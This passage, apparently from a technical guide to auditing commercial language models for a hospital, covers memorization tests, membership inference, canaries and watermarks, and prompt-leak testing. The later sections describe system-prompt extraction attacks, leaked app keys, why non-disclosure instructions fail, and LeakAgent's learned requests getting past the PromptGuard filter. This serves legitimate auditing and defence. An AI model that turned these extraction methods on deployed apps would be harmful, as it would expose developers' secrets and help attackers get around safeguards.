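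*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* checks for chance matches by comparing each of 30 books with replies that the fine-tuned models wrote for three unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, well below the main results. But the models wrote those replies from summaries of the unrelated books, so the check cannot measure how much a summary of the right book helps. The result also gives some support to Cooper's concern, because 11.1% is higher than the original GPT-4o's coverage of the books it was asked about (7.36%).

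The study also reports that a summary's similarity to its excerpt barely predicts how much the models reproduce. All the correlations are within 0.09 of zero, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. However, this analysis uses the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper already accepts those matches. It doesn't show how many of the five-word matches come from the summaries.

It is hard to judge memorization from the coverage score alone. GPT-4o's coverage was almost the same for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* (38.5%) and Emily Henry's *Beach Read* (38.0%), but the longest run was 212 words for *Americanah* and 17 words for *Beach Read*. *Americanah* had 30 runs of more than 20 words. The *Americanah* result is strong evidence of memorization, while the *Beach Read* result could be chance and help from the summaries.

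Further evidence indicates that the longer runs came from the weights. Of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one summarized in the prompt, and a summary of one scene could hardly have supplied the exact wording of another.

Cooper also disputes that the results would let readers avoid buying a book. The matches are scattered and out of order, and assembling them requires the book. Cooper estimates that generating the replies cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

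The objections therefore undermine the claim that the models reproduced 85–90% of a book. They don't undermine the finding, more important to a leak tester, that chat models can have stored passages of several hundred words even if they reproduced at most a couple of dozen consecutive words before fine-tuning. It remains unknown how much of each book the models have stored until someone runs the control that Cooper describes.

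### One version on one date

A vendor can change any part of this chain without telling the customer. Nasr and colleagues developed their attacks in late 2023 and early 2024 and report that the attacks worked on the versions of ChatGPT in use then. OpenAI later added a filter for repeated-word prompts, which would not have removed any memorized passages from the model's weights.

The model name in a request may be an alias that the vendor can point to a new version, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The vendor can also change a filter or the hidden system prompt without changing the name.

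A service can route requests for one model name to several different models. Suppose it sends 5% of requests to an older version that reproduces a certain letter in one of ten tries, while the main version never does. The letter appears in 0.5% of replies, so a tester needs about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With 50 tries, there is an 8% chance that no request reaches the older version.

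A vendor can also use different filters or versions in different regions and subscription tiers. In the book extraction study, ChatGPT's web app and its programming interface behaved differently. If the hospital's tester uses a trial account in one country and the staff use a business account in another, a clean test result may not apply to the staff's account.

A test report should therefore give the exact model name sent in the request and the one returned in the reply, along with the date and time, region, account type and access route. It should also record whether search, memory and other tools were on.

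### Detecting a change from outside

Asking a model for its version doesn't help much, because the answer comes from its training or system prompt and may be wrong. If the interface returns log-probabilities, the tester can record them for a few fixed prompts and compare them later to check for an update. Small differences may come from the hardware, so the tester first has to measure how much the values vary within one day.

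With text-only access, the tester can compare many replies to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a tree, and the model answers "oak" in 60 of 100 replies in September and in 40 of 100 in December. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester splits all 200 replies at random into two groups of 100 and counts how many more "oak" replies one group has than the other. The tester repeats this thousands of times and reports a change if less than 5% of the splits give a difference of 20 or more.

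This procedure raises a false alarm in at most about 5% of checks on an unchanged model. Its chance of detecting a real change depends on the size of the change. If the true share of "oak" falls from 60% to 40%, 100 replies on each date detect it about 81% of the time. If the share falls only to 55%, they detect it about 11% of the time, and the tester would need roughly 1,500 replies on each date to reach 80%. (These figures assume independent replies.)

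A weekly check with a 5% threshold produces two or three false alarms a year. A 0.1% threshold reduces that to about one every 20 years, but a check of 100 replies then detects the fall from 60% to 40% only about a third of the time. It is more practical to keep the 5% threshold and collect more replies after an alarm.

Ordinary questions, such as ones about trees, won't reveal a new filter that acts only on copied text. The tester should include a few famous passages that the model could recite in the original test. If it recited one in 18 of 20 tries in September and in none of 20 in December, chance is not a credible explanation. The tester still can't tell whether the vendor changed the weights, the refusal training or a filter. A filter for private data might also change without affecting famous passages.

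### When to test again

The hospital should repeat its leak test when the vendor announces a new version or retires the old one, when the model name in the replies changes, or when a comparison of replies indicates that the model has changed. It should also retest after changes to its own setup, such as a new system prompt, region or subscription. Since the hospital can't see some changes, it also makes sense to repeat the test at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months for a system that handles patient letters.

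A new extraction method is also a reason to retest an unchanged model. In 2023, ChatGPT was the only production model on which Nasr and colleagues knew the repeated-word attack to work. In the follow-up, they used the attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 training documents for $113. The attack had failed on GPT-4 in their tests, but after that model was fine-tuned, about one in five of its replies contained memorized text.

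## Testing whether particular data was used in training

A model may be unable to reproduce a letter it was trained on. Suppose the hospital discovers that a contractor left 500 discharge letters on a public server for a month. It will want to know whether the vendor collected them for training, even if no prompt can extract any of them. Testers can try to answer this with membership inference, which uses the probability the model assigns to each letter's wording. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

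### Estimating probabilities from text alone

Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't trained on. A tester who can see only the model's text output has to estimate that probability from many replies.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, present a method called WPMIA that does this one word at a time. The tester sends the opening of the text, asks for only the next word, and repeats the request M times. Then the tester adds the real next word to the opening, whatever the model answered, and asks for the word after that. The estimated probability of the real word x after the opening c is

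p̂(x | c) = (1/M) · Σ K(x, wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the word in the j-th reply and K is the credit it earns. An exact match earns 1, and other words earn less the further they are from x in meaning:

K(x, w) = exp((cos(x, w) − 1) / τ).

Here cos(x, w) is a similarity score of at most 1, computed by a small separate model, and τ controls how fast the credit falls as similarity decreases. Suppose the next word in the hospital's leaflet is "swollen", and ten replies contain "swollen" six times, "inflamed" three times and "painful" once. If τ is 0.1 and the similarity to "swollen" is 0.8 for "inflamed" and 0.5 for "painful", each "inflamed" gets a credit of about 0.14 and "painful" gets about 0.007, so the estimate is 0.64. The partial credit helps because the right word is often missing from a sample of only ten replies.

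The method then averages the logarithms over the L words of the text:

LL = (1/L) · Σ log(ε + p̂(xᵢ | cᵢ)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. A high LL may only mean that the text is easy to predict. The tester therefore calculates it three times: for the text alone (LL₀), after several reference texts that the model has not trained on (LL_non), and after several that it has (LL_mem). The final score is

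S = (LL_non − LL_mem) / LL₀.

Putting unfamiliar text before a passage tends to lower the passage's probability more if the model was trained on that passage. LL_non is the passage's log-likelihood after the unfamiliar text. If LL₀ and LL_mem are both −2, the score is 0.3 when LL_non is −2.6 and 0.05 when LL_non is −2.1. The higher score more strongly suggests that the passage was in the training data.

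The usual measure of such a test is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect test gives 100. On the open model Pythia 6.9B, LL₀ alone reached 58.8. Using non-member references raised this to 75.5, and using both kinds raised it to 84.8.

The researchers also tested three commercial models on 120 presumed members and 120 non-members, all 32-word passages from Wikipedia. They set M to 10 and used seven reference texts of each kind.

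| Model | AUC | Members found at 5% false positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.3 | 22.1% | $241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2 | 36.5% | $78 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 91.0 | 67.3% | $267 |

On average, the test correctly flagged 42% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. It took about 237,000 requests per model, or roughly 1,000 per passage, because the tester must sample every word under three conditions. More samples would probably help, since raising M from 10 to 100 on Pythia raised the AUC from 68.3 to 84.5.

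These commercial models are now old. WPMIA needs only text and random sampling, so the hospital could try it on GPT-6 Astra. But that model reasons before it answers, which might change the word it outputs and would make each one-word reply cost more.

### Two related tests

WPMIA builds on SimMIA, which Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, published in January. SimMIA also samples one word at a time, but it uses only non-member references:

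S = −(1/L) · Σ s(xᵢ | P, cᵢ) / s(xᵢ | cᵢ),

where s is the average similarity between the real word and the sampled words, and P is the set of reference texts. Yi and Li sample single words because a model that writes a long continuation drifts away from the original. When they let Pythia write whole continuations instead, the AUC fell from 70.1 to 55.8.

Yi and Li reported an AUC of 86.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA on the same model and benchmark, they got 60.5. The cause is unclear, but Yi and Li had already found that results vary with the choice of reference texts. A hospital that runs such a test once should not put much trust in the exact score.

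In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) described an earlier method that uses longer continuations. They gave a model the first half of a text and typically sampled 50 continuations. They scored each one by the share of the real second half that lay in matching runs above a minimum length, then combined the scores, for example by taking the highest. The method resembles an extraction test but also counts short overlaps.

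Much of the method's apparent success on Wikipedia articles probably came from differences in topic and date between members and non-members. It reached an AUC of 84 on GPT-4 and 83 on GPT-4o when the presumed members dated from before 2017 and the non-members from after 1 March 2024. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 57 and 55, respectively. This second comparison may be too strict, though, because a new version can keep sentences from the old one that the model trained on.

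### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the hospital tests 10,000 letters and the vendor trained on 1% of them. At the average rates that Niu and colleagues report, the test flags 42 of the 100 letters that the vendor used and 495 of the 9,900 that it did not. A positive result is therefore right about 8% of the time (42 of 537). The figure is about 12% at the rates for GPT-5 Chat and about 4% at the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5.

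This is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should judge membership tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. If a test could still find 42% of members at that rate, 81% of its positives would be correct. The WPMIA experiment cannot show whether its test does this, because with 120 non-members, one false positive makes the rate almost 1%.

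Bad reference texts can also make the test unreliable. Niu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the 14 reference texts for Pythia. With two wrong labels, the AUC fell from 84.8 to 79.8, and with six it fell to 48.7, no better than guessing. Correctly labelled references from GitHub gave an AUC of only 56.5, because program code is too different from Wikipedia articles.

An outsider can write new private texts to serve as non-members, or use documents published after the training cutoff. Members are harder to find, but Niu and colleagues suggest using old public documents that the vendor probably trained on, or passages that the model completes from its training. With synthetic references of both kinds, the AUC on Pythia was 75.3. The hospital doesn't know of any discharge letters that the vendor trained on, so it would need substitutes like these.

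### Why outsiders cannot bound the false-positive rate

The 5% false-positive rate in these experiments applies to Wikipedia passages that Niu and colleagues chose, but the hospital needs to know how often the test would flag one of its own letters if the vendor had not trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody outside the vendor can put a limit on that rate for a closed model.

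For a letter x and a training set D₀ that does not contain it, the rate is

Pr(the test flags x | the model was trained on D₀).

The probability is over the randomness in training. To measure it directly, someone would have to train the model many times without the letter and count how often the test still flags the letter. The hospital has neither the training data nor the money to do this, so it has to estimate the rate another way.

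Most researchers run the test on texts that cannot have been in the training data, usually because they are newer than the training cutoff. But newer texts also differ from older ones in content. A letter from 2019 describes treatments that appear in thousands of other training documents, while a letter from this autumn may mention a drug approved last month. The model may well assign the older letter a higher probability even if it was trained on neither.

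Even perfectly similar comparison letters could give the wrong false-positive rate. Suppose that in half of all possible training runs without the letter, the model would by chance give it a suspiciously high probability, but that no run would do so for the comparison letters. Testing the comparison letters would then yield an estimate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

Some researchers reduce the difference in dates by comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff. This does not help with older documents, and it can make the test very weak. For example, a vendor whose model has an April cutoff may have last collected a website in January, and then none of the site's April pages are in the training data.

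Others compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because that name also appears in the reviews and fan pages it trained on. Testing with the hospital's leaflet has the same problem if patients quote it in online forums.

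### Do the newer methods solve the problem?

WPMIA and SimMIA estimate a model's probabilities better than earlier text-only methods did. But even with exact probabilities, the hospital would not know what they would have been if the model had not trained on the letter, so the same argument applies to these methods. Yi and Li's benchmark also has the weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe. Its presumed members are Wikipedia passages about events in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are about events between March and September 2025. A model can learn about a 2015 event from newspapers without having trained on the Wikipedia passage.

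Several studies show how much such differences can matter. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than published membership tests on the same benchmarks. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent benchmarks for such differences and found severe ones in most of them, including Hallinan and colleagues'.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer comparison from OLMo 2's public training data. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by quality and date, and they removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier that saw only the texts could no longer tell the two groups apart. The best of 18 membership tests reached an average AUC of 68, although it used the model's token probabilities. Three tests that work from generated text alone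 scored between 49 and 52. (WPMIA and SimMIA were not among them.)

When Shi and colleagues removed the matching, AUCs changed by up to 42 points, some rising and others falling. AUCs also varied with the type of text, averaging 71 for school maths problems but only 60 for users' conversations with chatbots, which are closer to what a hospital sends.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to limit the share of false identifications among the texts that a test flags. This addresses the base-rate problem, since a hospital could ask for a list on which no more than, say, 10% of the letters are wrongly flagged. But to set such a limit for a closed model, the tester still needs similar texts that were not used in training.

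Averaging over 500 letters reduces random error, but if all the comparison letters are newer, the bias remains and the biased result looks more convincing.

The newer methods therefore do not answer Zhang and colleagues' objection. A high score may be a reason to ask the vendor about a letter, but it is not good enough evidence for an accusation. Extraction is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is practically zero for a long, unusual passage. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the court in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

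### Why a random string gives a known error rate

The hospital can choose comparison texts in advance only for data it has not yet sent. It writes a list X of different strings, draws one at random, and plants only that string, called the canary, in the data. Later, a tester uses the model to rank the list from most to least likely and reports that the data was used in training if the canary is among the top k.

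The false-positive rate of this test is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings on the list. The proof by Zhang and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Assume that the vendor did not train on the canary. The draw then had no effect on the model, which would be the same whichever string the hospital had drawn.
2. Take that model as given. It puts the list in a certain order, and at most k strings are in the top k. (Tied strings all get the lowest of their places, so ties cannot add extra winners.)
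3. The canary is equally likely to be any string on the list, so the chance that it is one of those k is at most k/|X|.
4. This is true of every model that the vendor might have trained, so it is also true on average.

In a list of 1,000 strings, counting a canary in the top ten as a positive gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and counting only first place gives at most 0.1%. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that the vendor trained on its data, and that the canary would rank first half the time if the vendor did. A first-place rank would then raise the probability to at least 83%, compared with about 8% for a positive in the WPMIA example.

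The proof requires that the canary be drawn truly at random and have no influence on anything else in the training data, so it should be a meaningless string that nobody will quote. The hospital should choose k before it sees the ranking, and should leave the list and the drawn string with a lawyer so that it can later show that the draw came first.

### Ranking without log-probabilities

The proof holds for any way of ranking the list, as long as the tester treats every string alike. A crude ranking weakens the test but does not raise the false-positive rate, so canaries are suitable for text-only access.

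The hospital could, for example, combine ten colours, ten birds and ten towns into 1,000 phrases, pick one at random, such as "amber heron Bergen", and plant it as an archive code in invented letters. The tester sends the words that precede the code and asks for the next word 100 times, then repeats this with each of the ten colours added and with each of the 100 pairs of colour and bird added. This takes 11,100 requests across 111 openings. If the model returns "amber" in 20% of replies, "heron" in 30% of replies after "amber", and "Bergen" in 50% of replies after "amber heron", multiplying these rates gives the phrase an estimated probability of 3%. The tester ranks all 1,000 phrases by their estimated probabilities.

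The model may prefer "blue" to "amber" for reasons unrelated to the canary. This preference can hide a planted "amber", but it cannot cause extra false positives, because the hospital was just as likely to draw "blue". To reduce the problem, the tester can run the same test on a model released before the planting and rank the phrases by how much their probability rose between that model and the current one.

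A longer code is simpler to test. Suppose the canary is a nine-digit number drawn from a billion possibilities, and the tester asks for it 3,000 times. The replies contain at most 3,000 different numbers, so the chance of the canary appearing by luck is at most three in a million. But the model has to remember the number well enough to write all of it, whereas ranking phrases can detect weaker memorization.

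### Copyright traps, watermarks and strings already in the data

Publishers can use the same idea to find out whether a vendor trained on their articles. In 2024, Meeus and colleagues proposed planting strings in web pages as "copyright traps". According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2024 proposal did not include ranking the strings or a way to limit the false-positive rate. A publisher can limit that rate by drawing the trap at random from a list, and can hide the trap from readers in text that browsers do not display.

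*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) gives an idea of how many copies a canary needs. The study looked for hashes in the public training data of BLOOM-176B, a large open model. Hashes are long, random-looking strings of letters and digits that software computes from files, and programmers often post them. The study compared the model's loss, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability, on these hashes and on newly drawn random strings. The loss on one long hash that occurred only 12 times was ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. A customer with text-only access cannot see the loss and would probably need more copies.

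*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses as ready-made canaries. Because people know how software generates these strings, a tester can generate valid alternatives years later. This could help with the letters on the contractor's server if they contained random document codes. It would not work with names, diagnoses and dates, because they are not randomly generated. The tester would also need to check that the codes did not appear anywhere else.

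One common watermarking scheme uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software then rewrites the whole text to favour green ones. If a model later writes more green words than would be likely by chance, this is evidence that the vendor trained it on the text. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

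*Leave No TRACE* (2025) tests a watermark of this general kind with text-only access. It checks only places where many different words could have come next, which rules out the word after "yours" in a letter's closing. In experiments with fine-tuned models, the signal was already pronounced when about half of the training data had the watermark. The method was weaker for short or predictable answers. A hospital's letters could reach that share in a model fine-tuned mainly on them, but they would be a tiny fraction of a general model's training data.

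### Testing a promise not to train on prompts

Vendors often promise not to train on what business customers send, though contract terms differ. The hospital can check for a breach by planting canaries in invented letters and sending these through the account, interface and settings that the promise covers. Prompts, uploaded files and ratings of replies should each have their own canary, so that a positive result shows which route the data took. The canaries should not appear in emails or on the hospital's website, because the vendor could collect them there without breaking the promise.

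The 12 copies in BLOOM are a reasonable minimum, and a few hundred would be safer for a text-only test. Each copy of the code should appear in a different letter, because vendors remove duplicate documents. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) suggests that canaries unlike the rest of the data can give the strongest signal, and describes generating them by sampling from a model at high temperature. But a vendor's quality filter is more likely to discard strange text, so the hospital might plant one odd canary and one that reads like ordinary prose.

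Copies of a code may leave little trace if the vendor uses customer conversations only for reinforcement learning, which mostly changes a model's style. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a test developed at Google for this case. The auditor puts a rare marker in documents, asks for answers with an unusual feature, such as a certain row of emoji, and gives good ratings to answers that have it. If the vendor trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the emoji when the marker appears.

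The researchers trained 100 models on questions about documents. Half of the models learned from the documents, and the rest only from the questions, answers and ratings. Canaries made up 1% of the data. The test identified 67% of the models that had used the documents, at a false-positive rate of 10%. In a second experiment, with meeting summaries, it identified 60%. The samples were small, and the 90% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 33% to 77%.

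Chen and colleagues estimate that 1% corresponds to between a hundred and a thousand or so conversations, since published datasets for this kind of training contain about 31,000 to 144,000 examples. Current vendors may use far more. The test also relies on log-probabilities, and replacing them with repeated sampling would require more queries. The researchers set the 10% threshold using models they had trained without the documents, which an outsider cannot do. The hospital could instead draw the pair of marker and feature at random from 20 possible pairs, and conclude that its data was used only if the drawn pair shows the strongest effect of the 20. The false-positive rate would then be at most 5%.

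Whole letters can serve as canaries too. The hospital could write 2,000 short invented letters, send a random half to the vendor and keep the rest private. It could then score all of them with WPMIA and check whether the letters it sent score higher. The random split removes the differences in date and style that undermine ordinary membership tests. Badly chosen reference texts would weaken the test but could not produce a systematic false alarm. At the prices that Niu and colleagues paid, testing a 32-word excerpt from each letter would cost between about $650 and $2,200.

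Canaries can't show up in tests until the vendor releases a model that it trained after they were planted. If the hospital plants its canaries in December 2026, it should test the current model immediately as a baseline, and then test every new version for at least a year or two. The published knowledge cutoff is only a rough guide to when a test becomes useful. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that training data can include material from after the official cutoff. Ten tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, can have up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the hospital should use a stricter threshold for each test.

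The product's memory feature can be mistaken for training if the tester uses the account that sent the letters. The tester should use an account at another organization that has never sent the code, with memory, search and files switched off. If the code appears only in the hospital's own account, memory is the likely source. If it also appears in the other account, the vendor may have trained on it, or a fault may have mixed the two customers' data. The hospital can tell which happened only from the vendor's records.

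### When the canary does not appear

A canary in 412th place out of 1,000 does not show that the vendor kept its promise. If the vendor trains on a random 1% of customer conversations and the hospital planted the canary in 100 of them, an average of one copy would reach the training data, and there is a 37% chance that none would. The hospital would have to plant about 1,200 copies to expect 12 in the training data.

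The vendor may also change the text before training. Ertan and colleagues had language models paraphrase documents, then fine-tuned other models on the paraphrases. These models still learned the content, but membership tests that had worked on models trained on the original wording were much less accurate on them. If a vendor summarizes customer conversations before training, an archive code would probably disappear, while a patient's medical history could survive. Quality filters, refusals and output filters can also hide a canary.

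Some of this uncertainty is measurable. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that a negative result from a test of whether a model reveals personal data gives no upper limit on leakage until somebody has validated the test on cases with known leakage, for example with canaries. As a positive control, the hospital could plant another canary through an account whose owner has agreed to training, if the vendor offers such accounts. If that canary appears and the hospital's own does not, the result is somewhat reassuring, though the vendor may process the two kinds of account differently.

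Several weak canaries can also make the test more sensitive. Suppose the hospital plants 20, each from its own list and each with a false-positive rate of 5%. Chance alone would produce one hit on average, three or more hits up to about 8% of the time, and four or more at most 1.6% of the time. Four hits would therefore be good evidence of training, even if no single canary ranked first.

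## Recovering the hidden system prompt

Leaks of hidden instructions are easier to test for than leaks of training data, because a customer who wrote the instructions knows exactly what a leak would look like.

### Whose instructions leak

When a nurse asks for a discharge letter, the model may also receive separate hidden instructions from the vendor and the hospital. A leak of the vendor's instructions mainly harms the vendor, since competitors can copy them and attackers can learn when the model refuses. Customers may also be harmed if attackers use this knowledge to get around the safeguards.

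A leak of the hospital's own prompt exposes its working rules, the names of its internal systems and anything else staff wrote in it. If an outside company built the application, the leak also exposes that company's design.

A model may mix the hospital's instructions with the vendor's in one reply. The hospital can compare the reply with its own prompt, but any text that doesn't match could come from the vendor's prompt or be made up by the model.

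### Scoring against a known prompt

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), gives two basic scores for a recovered prompt. The strict one requires every sentence of the true prompt to appear word for word somewhere in the guess. The looser one is

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 90%,

where |p| is the number of tokens in the true prompt and LCS(p, g) is the longest in-order overlap between the prompt and the guess, as in PrivacyGuard's loosest rule. With the 15 requests that had worked best in earlier trials, the researchers recovered 63% of test prompts from GPT-4 by the strict score and 86% by the looser one.

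Overlap scores can miss a change of meaning. A guess that omits only the word "never" from a 200-token prompt scores 99.5% but reverses a rule. In an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the true prompt tells a model to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A version that tells the model to refuse all three tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, while a faithful version with different wording and layout scores only 27.

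Other scores compare meaning. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is high if the two lists point in a similar direction. These scores can also mislead, by rating a poor recovery about as highly as a good one. In another example from Li and colleagues, the true prompt describes a stock-control assistant. One attack produced only a nearly empty stock report, while another recovered nearly all of the assistant's functions and rules. The two replies got similar meaning scores, 83 and 85.

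The researchers therefore also count how many of the prompt's important terms appear in the guess. The two replies score 43% and 100% on this measure. However, it doesn't penalize invented content, and the second reply scored 100% despite listing duties, such as regulatory compliance, that the true prompt never mentions. A tester should report at least one overlap score and one meaning score, and read some of the replies.

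Long prompts are harder to recover. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. An existing attack did worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and when software showed only the model's final answer and not its intermediate steps. Their own method recovered 31% of the important terms on average.

### Planting a code in the hospital's own prompt

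The hospital can avoid most of these scoring problems by planting a random string in a test copy of its prompt. If the string has 12 random letters and digits, the chance of an accidental match in 3,000 replies is less than one in a quadrillion, so a match almost certainly came from the prompt. Placing a different string at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt shows which parts leak.

The model could still paraphrase the rules without including the strings. To test for this, the hospital can draw one of 100 flower names at random and add a harmless rule that uses it, such as a rule about letters from the "Heather ward". The chance that the model's first answer about that rule names the right flower by luck is 1%.

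The test also needs a positive control. In a second copy of the prompt, the hospital can give the model permission to reveal the string on request. If the string still doesn't appear, a filter may be removing it, or the application may not be sending the prompt correctly. If it appears in the control but not in the real test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the leak rate for similar requests.

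The result applies to the hospital's prompt. The vendor may protect its own instructions differently.

### Checking a prompt that outsiders cannot see

A tester trying to recover the vendor's instructions has no planted string to look for and usually no true text to check the result against. Some vendors publish their prompts, which allows a comparison. Zhang and colleagues used a public version of Claude 3's system prompt for this purpose. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the text they recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast with the prompt xAI had published, and the two scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. They also tested two coding tools whose prompts are in public source code, and the score was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

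If the vendor published a system prompt before the model's knowledge cutoff, the prompt may have become training data, and the model might reproduce an old version from its weights. Recovered text that includes details the vendor changed after the cutoff is better evidence that the text came from the current input. The tester also needs the published prompt for the right product, because the chat app and the programming interface may have different prompts.

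When researchers don't have the real system prompt for comparison, they often rely on agreement across repeated answers, which has the same weakness here as for phone numbers. Zheng and colleagues had an automated agent question 41 commercial and open models, and counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced sufficiently similar text. They succeeded on all 41 by that standard, but classed 68% of the results as weak, containing little more than the model's identity and general guidelines, and only one as verbatim.

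Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer. A vendor is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own prompt, so at least some of this text probably came from training. A model that has learned to describe itself as helpful and honest can do so consistently even without a system prompt.

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with true similarity (r = 0.94) in tests with known prompts. But every test had a real prompt to find, and they acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy. A tester could check for false positives by asking the same questions of an open model with no system prompt, since any "hidden instructions" it produced would be invented.

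### Leaks from 1,200 commercial apps

The largest published test of real applications is *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers chose 200 apps from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They balanced the sample by popularity, function and category. They then took adversarial requests from public security collections and sent each one to each app ten times.

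The researchers concluded that 1,064 of the 1,200 apps, or 89%, leaked system prompt content. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

The researchers had two ways to confirm a leak. If an app listed contact details, they asked the developer whether the text was real. Otherwise, the same content had to appear in at least seven of ten replies to the same request, and two researchers had to judge independently that it was a leak. They contacted 368 developers, so even if each had built a different leaking app and confirmed the text, about two thirds of the 1,064 cases would still depend on the second method.

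That method can count text the model consistently makes up as a leak, and it can miss a real prompt that appears in only one reply out of ten. The 89% figure is uncertain, and it doesn't mean that 89% of apps revealed their whole prompt. But the main finding, that leaks are common, is credible. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability.

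Every leaked prompt revealed how the app worked, and some contained more sensitive material:

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking apps |
|---|---|
| Tool names, workflows and their settings | 5.1% |
| Text from the app's private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, address or other personal details | 2.9% |
| Keys, private service addresses or system identifiers | 1.6% |
| Internal safety rules for the underlying model | 0.8% |

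The system prompt of one popular travel-planning app contained a key for Amap, a Chinese map service. Anyone who obtained the key could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported the leak. That response is much stronger evidence that the text was real than seven matching replies.

### Why telling the model to keep quiet often fails

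About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions not to disclose the prompt. This shows that such instructions often fail, but it doesn't show how much they help, because outsiders couldn't see how many of the 136 other apps had them.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by giving known prompts to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The average meaning score of the recovered text was 0.72 without protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, though the instruction slightly raised Claude's score. A much longer instruction that described known attacks lowered the average to 0.59. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a prompt guessed from the app's public description.

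Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in three small open models. When a model writes a token, it gives more weight, or attention, to some parts of its input than to others. In successful attacks, from the first token of the reply, the model tended to give less attention to the instruction not to disclose and more to the attacker's request. The researchers developed a defence that shifts attention back to the instruction by adding trained vectors to the input. The defence requires access to the model's internals, so the vendor would have to install it.

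### LeakAgent and automated testing

LeakAgent, the tool by Nie and colleagues, trains a small open model to write adversarial requests. It sends each request to a target model, compares the reply with the true system prompt and rewards the small model for a close match. The small model gradually learns which requests reveal the prompt. The hospital could use this method on its own prompt because it knows the true text.

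Nie and colleagues trained LeakAgent on 88 prompts and tested it on 58 others. They repeated the adversarial requests ten times and recorded the best match for each prompt. The table gives the average on their own overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Target model | Handwritten requests | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.81 |
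| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.49 | 0.53 |

These scores somewhat overstate what an attacker could use, because an attacker who doesn't know the true prompt can't tell which reply matches it best. The models are also old now.

The researchers then tried the learned requests on 12 popular apps from the GPT Store and reported success on all 12, compared with nine for handwritten requests. They didn't know the true prompts, so they asked other researchers to judge whether the recovered text was related to the app. This is a weak test, because a model could write a related prompt from the app's name alone. The results with PromptGuard, a filter for adversarial requests, are more convincing. It stopped all of the handwritten requests, but LeakAgent's requests still worked on all 12 apps.

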